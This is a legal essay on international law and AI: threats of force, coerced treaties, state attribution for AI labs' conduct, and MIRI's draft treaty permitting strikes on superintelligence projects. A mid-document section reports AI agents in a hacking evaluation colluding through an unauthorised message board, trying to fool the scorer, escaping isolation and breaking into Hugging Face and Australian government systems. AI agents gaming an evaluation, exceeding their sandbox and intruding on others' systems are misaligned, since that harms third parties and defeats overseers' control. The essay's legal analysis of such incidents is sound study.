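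Military posture is harder to classify than speech. In the 1980s Nicaragua complained about American military manoeuvres near its borders, and the International Court of Justice was not satisfied that they amounted to a threat of force. The ruling suggests that a state will struggle to prove a threat from troop movements alone, but the judges gave almost no reasons, so it doesn't show that manoeuvres can never be one.

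Credibility is the most difficult element. Under Just Security's test, a threat must be "communicated to the threatened State, coercive, and capable of being carried out". The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a state makes an unlawful threat if it plainly lacks the means to carry it out. They also disagreed about a state that has the means but clearly doesn't intend to use them, such as one whose leader makes the threat only to appeal to voters at home.

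### Whether Trump threatened force

Just Security concluded that the American statements had broken Article 2(4) before any troops moved. Officials had repeatedly indicated they might use force if Denmark refused, the statements had alarmed Europe and Canada, and the raid on Caracas had shown what the American armed forces could do.

Thomas Lee, a Fordham law professor and former senior Pentagon lawyer, took the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Greenland Gambit Bolsters NATO Mission, Avoids Illegal War* (2026). Lee agreed that an invasion would be illegal, but thought the talk of one was "just talk to bring NATO members to the table". Trump had sent no carrier or amphibious groups to the North Atlantic, and Pentagon sources said nobody had asked them to draw up invasion plans.

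This evidence is about what Trump intended, which the Danes could not see. The Surinamese commander had no orders to attack either, but the tribunal still found a threat because his order to the crew implied that force might follow. Lee's own account of the purpose also supports calling Trump's words a threat, because if fear of an invasion made European governments negotiate, the words worked as threats usually do.

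Just Security has a stronger case than Lee. Lee's argument would be better if it had been clear at the time that Trump was bluffing, since the Tallinn experts left that case open, but it wasn't. Several European states put soldiers in Greenland partly as a trip wire, which they would hardly have done if everyone could tell he was bluffing. "The hard way" is vague and could have meant tariffs, but Trump had been asked about military force and had declined to rule it out.

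The governments were more cautious than the lawyers. Seven European leaders appealed in a joint statement to the Charter's principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity, but did not accuse the United States of an unlawful threat. They wanted Washington to back down quietly, so their restraint is weak evidence of their view of the law.

The promise at Davos ended the threat at most. It didn't make the earlier statements lawful.

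### How lawyers classified the tariffs

The prevailing view excludes economic pressure such as tariffs from Article 2(4), so the claim against them has to be that they are a prohibited intervention. In Verfassungsblog's *Greenland and US Annexation Threats* (2026), the legal scholar Alberto Alemanno writes that it is contested when economic pressure becomes unlawful coercion.

In SBS News' *Can Trump use tariffs to force a Greenland deal under international law?*, Donald Rothwell, an Australian professor of international law, said that "absolutely crippling tariffs" would raise questions of international law, but that these tariffs were "not at that point". Otherwise, the legality of each tariff would depend on the trade agreements between the United States and the country concerned. The economic evidence fits Rothwell's view that the tariffs were not crippling. CSIS cites estimates that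 American imports from some of the countries could fall by as much as 24 per cent, which is serious but not ruinous, and research showing that Americans pay about 96 per cent of the cost of tariffs.

The Greenland tariffs were mild compared with the American embargo on Nicaragua or the chip controls on China, but severity isn't the only thing that matters, and the tariffs came with a much plainer demand. The United States said they would last until it could buy Greenland. Few decisions are more central to a state's reserved domain than whether to keep its own territory. The tariff announcement also meets both conditions in the Friendly Relations Declaration, because the United States aimed to override a sovereign right and to gain an advantage from it.

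The European Union has its own definition of coercion in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. The law covers a foreign state that threatens trade measures to obtain a particular act from a member state and so interferes in its "legitimate sovereign choices", as quoted in Verfassungsblog's *It's Geoeconomics, Stupid* (2026). CSIS thought the tariff threat was clearly economic coercion of this kind. But the instrument is EU legislation, and the United States never agreed to it. Under general international law, the tariffs were probably close to the line between lawful pressure and unlawful coercion, and Trump dropped them before any state had to say whether they were lawful.

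### Treaties signed under threat

A powerful state usually wants a signed agreement that will bind the weaker state later, as well as immediate obedience. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state "procured" it by threatening or using force contrary to the principles of the UN Charter. The United States never joined the Convention, but Article 52 also reflects customary law.

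The standard example predates Article 52. In March 1939 Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, signed away his country's independence in Berlin after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Under Article 52, such a treaty is void from the start. Every clause is void, including any the weaker state likes, and that state can still object after complying for years.

Other states also have a duty not to recognise territorial gains made by the threat or use of force. The right of Greenland's inhabitants to self-determination was a further obstacle. Jacques Hartmann, a law professor, argues in *Trump's Greenland demands threaten international legal order* that this right lets them choose independence but doesn't let anyone transfer them to another state under pressure.

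Article 52 nearly covered economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the Convention, nineteen mostly developing states proposed defining "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that a state could then escape almost any bargain it had made from a weak position. The sponsors may well have had the votes, but the Convention would have been much less useful if the main trading powers had refused to join it. The sponsors agreed not to press the amendment. In return, the conference adopted a declaration in 1969 condemning military, political or economic pressure on a state to conclude a treaty. The declaration is not part of the Convention and does not make the resulting treaty void.

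In 2025, after Washington had threatened to suspend military aid, Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that gave the United States considerable advantages. TRT World Research Centre's *Coercion and Consequences* asks whether that threat could count as force under Article 52. On the prevailing reading it could not, even though Ukraine was using that aid to fight for its survival, because the United States was threatening to withhold its own help, not to attack.

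The Greenland agreement of September 2026 is a harder case, because this time there was talk of force. In February, the legal scholars Markus Gehring and Nasia Hadjigeorgiou argued in Verfassungsblog's *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law* (2026) that any transfer of sovereignty resulting from the American threats would be null and void, but the final text transfers none. American law treats the deal as an executive agreement rather than a treaty, but the Vienna Convention still applies, because it covers any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name.

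A challenge would depend on whether the threat "procured" the agreement. Iceland made a similar complaint in the early 1970s about its 1961 fisheries agreement with Britain, which was concluded while the Royal Navy was resisting Iceland's new fishing limits. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1973 that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void. But it would not act on a "vague general charge" without evidence, and found that the two governments had negotiated freely.

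Denmark would face the same difficulty if it ever complained. Trump had disavowed force eight months before the signing, the agreement expands on rights that the United States had held since 1951, and Danish ministers said the agreement respected their red lines. Lawyers who spoke to the International Bar Association disagreed about how free the choice had been. Federica D'Alessandra considered the agreement a conventional treaty that had defeated the talk of annexation, while Elsa Wyllie thought it was probably "the least bad" option for Denmark and Greenland. Both could be right, because a state may choose the least bad option under heavy pressure and still be bound, unless the pressure included an unlawful threat of force that was still in effect when it signed.

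### State B receives A's terms

In the two-state example, A now has a decisive AI advantage. It sends B a draft treaty under which B would stop training advanced AI and admit A's inspectors. B would never accept these terms from a state of equal power.

In one version, A's envoy says that A's weapons could disable B's air defences and missiles in an afternoon, and that A hopes it will never have to use them. This is a threat of force at least as clear as the order to the oil rig, and A can't claim self-defence, since B hasn't attacked anyone. If B signs because of the remark, the treaty is void, even if inspections would have been a good idea. B may not respond with force, because a threat is not an armed attack, but it may take countermeasures.

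A more careful envoy might say only that A would use its weapons to defend itself. That statement would be lawful on its face, as the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons implies, and B would have to show from the timing and setting that A meant something else.

In another version, A threatens to cut B off from its AI services and says nothing about weapons. B's hospitals, banks and ministries depend on models that run in A's data centres, so B might give in faster than it would to a vague military warning. But threatening to withhold its own services is economic pressure, which neither Article 2(4) nor Article 52 covers.

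B would have a strong claim of prohibited intervention, stronger than Denmark's over the tariffs. A's demand is just as explicit, the subject is just as clearly B's own business, and the harm would be far worse because B has no other supplier. It is less clear what B would gain by winning, because no rule makes a treaty void on the ground that it was obtained through prohibited intervention. B could argue that A must release it from the treaty as reparation, but B's hospitals would still depend on A while it made that argument.

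The answer might change if A's software ran on B's own machines and A threatened to send a command to disable them. A would then be threatening to interfere with B's property, and the threat would be as close to force as the lockout of B's cluster.

In the last version, A sends the draft treaty with a polite covering letter that mentions neither weapons nor services, because B's government already knows what A can do. The law on threats almost certainly doesn't apply. A has communicated only a proposal, and the Tallinn experts did not count merely possessing a capability as a threat. If knowing the other side's strength were enough to void a treaty, hardly any agreement between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons would be valid.

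B has a stronger case if A earlier said or did something that makes its polite letter read as a threat. An explicit threat from the previous winter might count, if A had never convincingly withdrawn it. Just Security makes a similar point about Greenland, that a head of state's repeated threats are hard to discount. A demonstration might count too, such as inviting B's generals on the eve of the talks to watch A disable copies of B's missile controls. But a government that is far enough ahead doesn't need to threaten or demonstrate anything, and if A does neither, B will have no evidence of a threat to show a court.

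## When a company or its AI agents act: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In every case so far, State A's government chose what to do to State B. But private companies build the most advanced AI, and their systems sometimes act in ways nobody at the company chose. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although neither OpenAI nor any government had told them to.

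### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and then began to cheat together.

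METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack started on 11 July, and activity had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. METR's figures are approximate, partly because its investigators analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts by relying heavily on AI tools, which they say are often unreliable.

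According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It also admits that one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what this meant.

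California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The claims rest on California's own law against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. The complaint says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company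 spokesperson replies that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Why Article 2(4) was never in play

Article 2(4) binds states "in their international relations". OpenAI isn't a state, Hugging Face is another American company, and no government ordered the break-in, so the question of whether the harm was serious enough to count as force doesn't arise. California is suing a company under California law, but a U.S. state isn't a state for the purposes of Article 2(4).

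An earlier incident did cross a border. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics service while researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. It read internal files but, as far as OpenAI could tell, no individual patient records. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also entered the systems of three other Australian agencies. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

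The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. If an American intelligence agency had sent the agent, Australia might have accused the United States of violating its sovereignty, but the intrusion would still not have been a use of force, since it caused no physical damage. Because OpenAI acted on its own, Australia's complaint is mainly against the company. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said a task force would consider law enforcement and new legislation.

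### When a lab's conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out when conduct is attributed to a state. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence agencies, and of bodies that its law empowers to exercise public authority, such as a private company that runs a prison. It is also responsible for the conduct of anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

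Regulating an AI lab doesn't bring the lab under any of these rules. If it did, governments would be responsible for the acts of every bank and airline they supervise. A lab stays outside the rules even if the law requires it to test its models for hacking ability and some agents escape during a test, because the government required only the test.

Funding isn't enough to make a state responsible either. In Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat abuses by the American-backed contras as American acts, because it found no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. A war crimes tribunal later proposed a looser test for organised armed groups, "overall control", but in 2007 the Court declined to use it for state responsibility. Paying for a lab's data centres therefore doesn't make a government responsible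 for what the lab's agents do, though the government is still responsible for its own decision to help.

When a state has a contract with an AI lab, whether the lab's acts count as the state's depends on what the lab does. If a defence ministry buys a model and its own officers run it, the officers' acts are the state's and the lab is only a supplier. If the ministry hires the lab to break into a foreign network, the lab's acts are the state's because the lab is following the state's instructions. The same is true if a statute lets the lab trace and disable foreign hackers as the police would, because the lab is then exercising public authority.

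A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, and of bodies exercising public authority, even when they exceed their orders. It generally isn't responsible when a contractor does a lawful job in an unlawful way, unless the state had effective control of the operation. If the Pentagon had hired OpenAI to run the July tests, the break-in would probably still not have been an act of the United States, because the Pentagon would have asked for tests in an isolated environment.

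A government that takes over a lab by buying its shares doesn't automatically become responsible for what the lab does. The Commission treats state-owned companies as separate from the state, unless they exercise public authority or the state uses its control to obtain a particular result. If the government moves the lab into the defence ministry, the researchers become officials, and the state is responsible even for official experiments that exceed what their superiors approved.

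The leading case on adopted conduct concerns the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice didn't attribute the militants' initial attack to Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders approved it and decided to prolong it.

Suppose a lab in State A wrecks State B's computing cluster on its own initiative, giving A a decisive AI advantage. If A's president merely praises the lab, A probably hasn't adopted the attack as its own. But A does adopt it if its government keeps the operation going and uses it to bargain with B. A cautious government would therefore keep the lead without commenting on the attack.

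### What a state owes when it only fails to prevent harm

Even if the lab's conduct isn't attributable to A, A may have breached its own duty. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody, though the court didn't find that Albania had laid them. The judges said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

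Lawyers call this duty "due diligence." It requires a state to make a reasonable effort, not to guarantee success. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says international law "arguably" requires states to take care with the AI agents they allow companies to develop and deploy on their territory, including agents that merely malfunction.

The Tallinn Manual's experts accepted due diligence as a binding rule for cyber operations with serious consequences for another state, but the United States and Britain have said that state practice doesn't yet establish such a rule. The experts thought the rule obliged a state to stop an operation that it knows about or should know about, but not to take general preventive measures.

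On that view, Australia has a weak claim against the United States, because the US government could hardly have stopped an intrusion in June that OpenAI itself didn't notice until August. A future victim would have a better argument, since the government now knows that such agents can escape from a test. But the victim may need to show that the government knew about the particular operation, not just the general risk.

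If A ignored clear warnings that its lab was attacking B, B could take countermeasures to make A intervene, but B couldn't claim that A had used force. Some governments, including the United States, assert a right to use force in self-defence against private attackers in a country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many lawyers dispute that right, and even if it exists, it would apply only if the harm were grave enough to count as an armed attack.

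### Whether a state must intend force

Attribution is simple when a state runs the AI itself. Suppose state A's military cyber command sends agents to copy files from state B's network, and the agents burn out B's chips instead. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". Hattie was discussing criminal law, but the same reasoning applies here. Lawyers have to look at the intent of the people who deployed the agents, and in this example none of them wanted to damage anything.

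Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, asks in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) whether A has nevertheless breached Article 2(4). Most scholars who have considered the question, including Olivier Corten, think a state breaches the article only if it intends to use force, and they usually add that it must intend to use that force against the state that suffers the harm. On their view, A hasn't breached the article, because it only meant to spy.

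These scholars argue partly from related rules, noting that threats and coercion are deliberate by nature and that Article 2(4) bans threats and force in the same sentence. Buchan replies that each rule has its own content, and that violence defines force.

Their main precedent is from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of an outdated map. China protested against a gross violation of its sovereignty but didn't cite Article 2(4). Buchan reads the protest differently. China said the bombing broke international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. Since they were complaining about a bombing, they probably had the Charter's ban on force in mind. This reading is plausible, but the evidence is thin because none of the three states named the article.

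Governments' recent statements on cyber operations give Buchan better support. None of the statements Buchan examined makes intent a condition. New Zealand uses the same foreseeability test as Australia, and the African Union takes expected effects into account. The United States has listed intent as one factor among several.

Buchan would instead limit A's responsibility through causation. The harm must be one that would not have happened without A's conduct and that a reasonable state in A's position would have expected. If A's surveillance drone crashes in a storm over B and hurts people, A has used force if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if they had predicted good weather and the storm was a freak event.

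This test is demanding for states that use AI. A state that deploys a badly tested system can expect almost anything from it, so Buchan would hold the state responsible for almost any damage it causes. Buchan also imagines software that is built only to copy data but decides by itself to delete data or shut down networks. The state would be responsible unless it had been reasonably confident beforehand about how the software would behave. Buchan thought AI had not yet reached this stage. The July break-in came close to that stage, since OpenAI had set its agents a hacking exercise and they attacked a real company that nobody had chosen as a target.

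One objection is that nobody can be very confident about how advanced AI will behave, so Buchan's test could make a state responsible for nearly every accident. Buchan denies that his test imposes strict liability, because unforeseeable accidents remain outside Article 2(4). But as AI becomes more capable and less predictable, few accidents may count as unforeseeable.

### A standard of reasonable care

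A competing view is that a state shouldn't be responsible if it took reasonable care. Lawyers have developed this view mainly for mistaken self-defence. Suppose state A's unmanned submarines misclassify the passage of two of state B's warships as an attack and sink them. A similar mistake happened in 1988, when the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down. The United States suggested that such a mistake might not be unlawful, and Britain, France and several other states seemed to agree. Iran answered that even a real mistake would have been grossly negligent.

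Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, it also matters whether a state's belief that it was under attack was reasonable given the information it had at the time. Milanovic tentatively accepts a narrow excuse for honest and reasonable mistakes in split-second decisions about self-defence.

A standard of reasonable care for AI would focus on what A did before deploying the submarines. A careful state would train them on enough good data, test them in realistic conditions, have friendly hackers attack them and pit them against other AI systems. If A did all this and the submarines still sank B's ships, A would not have broken the law.

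Buchan's test could give a different answer, because harm can be foreseeable even after every reasonable precaution. In his example, a technician accidentally releases an AI version of Stuxnet from a nuclear plant. Under his test, the state that planted the malware is responsible for the damage abroad, even if it took reasonable steps to confine the malware. The two standards often lead to the same result, though, because Buchan also accepts that thorough testing can make a failure unforeseeable.

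Reasonable care is a better standard for emergencies than for sabotage or espionage. If a state believes missiles are on their way, it has to decide at once, and that is a good reason to excuse an honest mistake. The same excuse doesn't apply to a state that sends AI agents into a rival's network, so that state should bear the risk that the agents do more than it wanted.

If US Cyber Command had run OpenAI's tests and the agents had burned out B's chips, the United States would probably be responsible under either standard, because its staff would have seen agents escape their restrictions weeks earlier. It would avoid responsibility only if Article 2(4) required intent.

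Counting accidents as force is risky, because under the American view of self-defence B could claim a right to respond to an accident with missiles. The Lowy Institute commentary warns that leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to decide how to respond, and could mistake an accident for an attack.

### Seizing power in one's own country

A group could also use AI to take over the country it lives in. Suppose a few of B's generals, or the executives of its leading lab, use AI to disable the loyal parts of the army and take power. However violent this is, it doesn't breach Article 2(4), because no state has used force against another. The plotters would be committing serious crimes under B's law, but if the coup succeeded, they would control the police and the courts.

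Article 2(4) applies if another state is involved. If A arms and trains the plotters, it uses force against B, as the United States did against Nicaragua. If A only funds them, it commits prohibited intervention. Supplying them with an AI system could be either, depending on what the system does. A system that guides armed drones is a weapon for this purpose, while one that writes propaganda is not.

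The article also bars foreign states from invading to reverse the coup without a recognised justification. The Security Council provided one in 1994, when it authorised force to remove the military rulers who had overthrown Haiti's elected president. Consent may be another. In 2017 West African troops entered the Gambia at the request of Adama Barrow, who had won the presidential election but whose predecessor refused to leave. Lawyers disagree about whether a leader who doesn't control the country can give valid consent, and after an AI-enabled coup the legitimate leader might control nothing.

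Once the plotters govern B, Article 2(4) binds them in their dealings with other countries. Under the Commission's articles, when a rebel movement becomes the new government, the state is also responsible for what the movement did on its way to power. If the plotters' agents had wrecked a neighbour's data centres during the coup, the neighbour could argue that B had used force against it.

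## Making the AI project itself the trigger: a draft treaty on superintelligence

No existing rule lets a state attack a rival merely for building superintelligence. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft treaty that would create one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until developers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. It acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

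### What the draft bans

Each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand whether a new system will have that ability, so in practice the draft limits the computation used in training.

A party could not allow any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²² operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, since otherwise a small, hidden cluster might eventually be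 enough to build superintelligence.

These limits would stop work that is now routine. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computation. If the 100,000 chips in State B's cluster were H100s running at half their rated speed, they would reach the limit in under six hours.

### When a party could strike

Article XII of the draft would let a party take "Protective Actions" if it had "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to. The party could hack the project, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military means.

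The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development exceeding the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developers say they are doing. This removes most of the difficulty there would normally be in proving a project's purpose, because a party would need evidence of the size of a training run rather than of anyone's intentions.

Force is meant to be a last resort, so except in an emergency, a party would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could not use a strike as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. It would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended.

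A Protective Action must also be "necessary and proportionate". The same words limit self-defence, where force must be needed to stop an armed attack. Under Article XII, force would only have to be needed to stop an AI project, so bombing B's cluster could qualify even if B had never threatened anyone.

The parties would agree not to treat a strike that met these conditions as aggression, or as a justification for using force in return. The coalition's Executive Council would review each strike afterwards. But the council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so it apparently couldn't rule against either country without that country's agreement.

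### Can a state agree in advance to be bombed?

If B had signed the treaty and then cheated, A could argue that B had consented to the strike. Consent normally makes foreign force lawful, but most lawyers also regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), which no treaty may override. Butchard's *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent* addresses the apparent contradiction between such a norm and its accepted exceptions. One common answer is that the ban covers only force used without valid consent, so a government that invites foreign troops isn't opting out of it.

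The African Union offers the closest precedent for consent by treaty. Under Article 4(h) of its founding act, it may intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU’s Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) argues that members consented to such force by ratifying the act, even if they dislike a later intervention.

The Institut de Droit International, a long-established body of international lawyers, takes a stricter view in its *10th Commission* (2011). Even where a treaty provides for military assistance, the text requires a new request for the specific case. This rule covers help that a government wants, and it would be odd to require less for an attack that the government opposes.

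Practice gives the stricter view some support. In December 2015 the African Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, whose president threatened to fight it. The union's leaders dropped the plan the next month. They may have worried more about a war than about the law, but they did not treat Burundi's ratification as settling the matter.

Consent can also end. In a 2005 case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. That consent did not depend on a treaty with a notice period, so the ruling doesn't quite cover the MIRI draft, which requires a party to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. But under the draft, a state can face Protective Actions even after it has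 left, when A could hardly claim that B still consented.

Advance consent works better for narrow acts. Under a 2004 agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction if Liberia doesn't answer their request within two hours. A similar arrangement could cover shipments of AI chips. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut the clusters down. If B had agreed to the switch and to the conditions for using it, A would have a much stronger legal case for pressing it than for bombing B's clusters.

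### A state that never signed

The draft also allows strikes on states outside the treaty. It describes their activities as violations of its articles, but a state can't violate a treaty it hasn't joined. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent. If B never signed, the United States and China could not make it lawful to bomb B by agreeing between themselves.

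Many states would be in B's position at first. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) cites a UN study of prominent international efforts to govern AI, which found that seven rich countries had joined all of them and more than a hundred states had joined none.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, arguing that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. But being ahead in AI isn't an armed attack. Their main fear is that the builders would lose control of the AI, as they expect, and this makes the argument even harder to sustain, because a government that causes a disaster by accident has been reckless but hasn't decided to attack anyone.

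MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the proposal to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Hitler. The comparison helps explain why the United States and China might cooperate, but Hitler had already invaded other countries. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not an external threat in the way a hostile state is.

The plea of necessity better fits the fear of an accident. It can excuse a breach of international law if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more reached the coast. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. But under its articles on state responsibility, the plea can't excuse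 a breach of a peremptory norm, so it would not cover airstrikes on another country. It might cover sabotage that fell short of force, but A would have to show that the danger was real and close, because the Court held in 1997 that fear of a possible peril is not enough.

The agreement would still change how its parties behaved towards one another. If the United States bombed a data centre in a third country, China would already have promised not to treat the strike as a provocation, making war between the United States and China less likely. The third country, having made no such promise, could defend itself and ask other states outside the agreement for help. It might also ask a party with which it had an earlier defence pact, and that party's two promises would then conflict.

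### What the Charter would do to the clause

Under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other treaty. Article XII permits a party to strike but does not require it to, so a party could comply with both texts by never striking. If it did strike, Article XII could not excuse a breach of Article 2(4) of the Charter.

Cyprus made a similar argument to the Security Council in 1964. It had signed a treaty in 1960 in which Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Cyprus argued that the Charter ruled out reading this as a right to use force. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and the legal argument has never been settled.

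The ban's peremptory status is a greater danger to the draft. Article 103 would leave the rest of the agreement in force, but under the Vienna Convention a treaty is void as a whole if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time it is concluded. A clause that permitted unlawful airstrikes could therefore void the training limits and inspections too. Lawyers disagree about whether every minor use of force breaches a peremptory norm, but they agree that aggression, such as bombing another state's territory, does. Under the UN's definition, no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression, so the parties could not change a strike's legal character by agreeing to call it something else.

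A court would probably uphold the agreement by reading Article XII narrowly, as permitting only force that the Charter already allows. The clause's reference to Article 51 would support that reading. Each strike would then need the same legal justification it needs today.

The drafters' precedents don't help much with this problem. Scher and colleagues list Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also cites Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for explicitly legal military action, but Chapter VII gives that power to the Security Council. Even regional bodies, which the Charter expressly recognises, may not take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, and a coalition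 of two great powers has no better claim to act alone. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* reads the authorisation rule as apparently requiring a positive decision from the Council before the African Union acts.

### Why the drafters put force in writing

Arms-control treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell it out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences, and because a written rule can include safeguards. Both reasons rest on their view that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and a ban that one country could ignore would not prevent it.

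MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues for openness at more length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and that wars have started because one government misread another's warning. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have diplomats tell it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons.

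This is sensible advice about deterrence, but it makes the legal position worse because a clearer warning makes it easier to prove a threat of force. Such a threat is unlawful if the strike itself would be.

It is also doubtful that strikes would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by a member of the same team seven months before the draft, argued that the sabotage threatened under MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence proposal, would probably delay a rival's AI project without stopping it. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress. Force that can't achieve its purpose is also hard to defend legally as necessary. The draft partly answers the objection by having parties act earlier, when chips are already in a limited number of known places and nobody is close to superintelligence. But the earlier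 a party strikes, the weaker its claim that the danger is imminent.

The evidence may also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles. Under Article XII, the state that wanted to strike would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible, and the Executive Council would review the decision only afterwards. If the target had nuclear weapons, a mistaken strike could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent.

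### What the Security Council can already do

The Charter already contains a lawful way to stop a dangerous AI project. Under Article 39 the Security Council may determine that a situation is a "threat to the peace", without finding that anyone has used force or broken any law. It may then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise military action under Article 42. All UN members must carry out its binding decisions, whether or not they have signed an AI treaty.

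The Council has repeatedly applied these powers to weapons programmes. In January 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat to international peace and security. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device on its own territory in 2006. The Council called the test a clear threat to peace, banned further tests and imposed sanctions. Later that year it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, although the treaty doesn't forbid enrichment as such. The Council could likewise order B to stop a training run that no treaty forbids.

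Other precedents do not involve such weapons. In 1966 the Council found a threat to the peace in Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence, and authorised Britain to stop oil tankers supplying it, by force if necessary. The Council could authorise a navy to stop chip shipments in the same way. In 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it ordered no sanctions or military action. That finding did not depend on anyone having released the virus on purpose, so the Council could also find a threat in an AI that its makers might fail to control.

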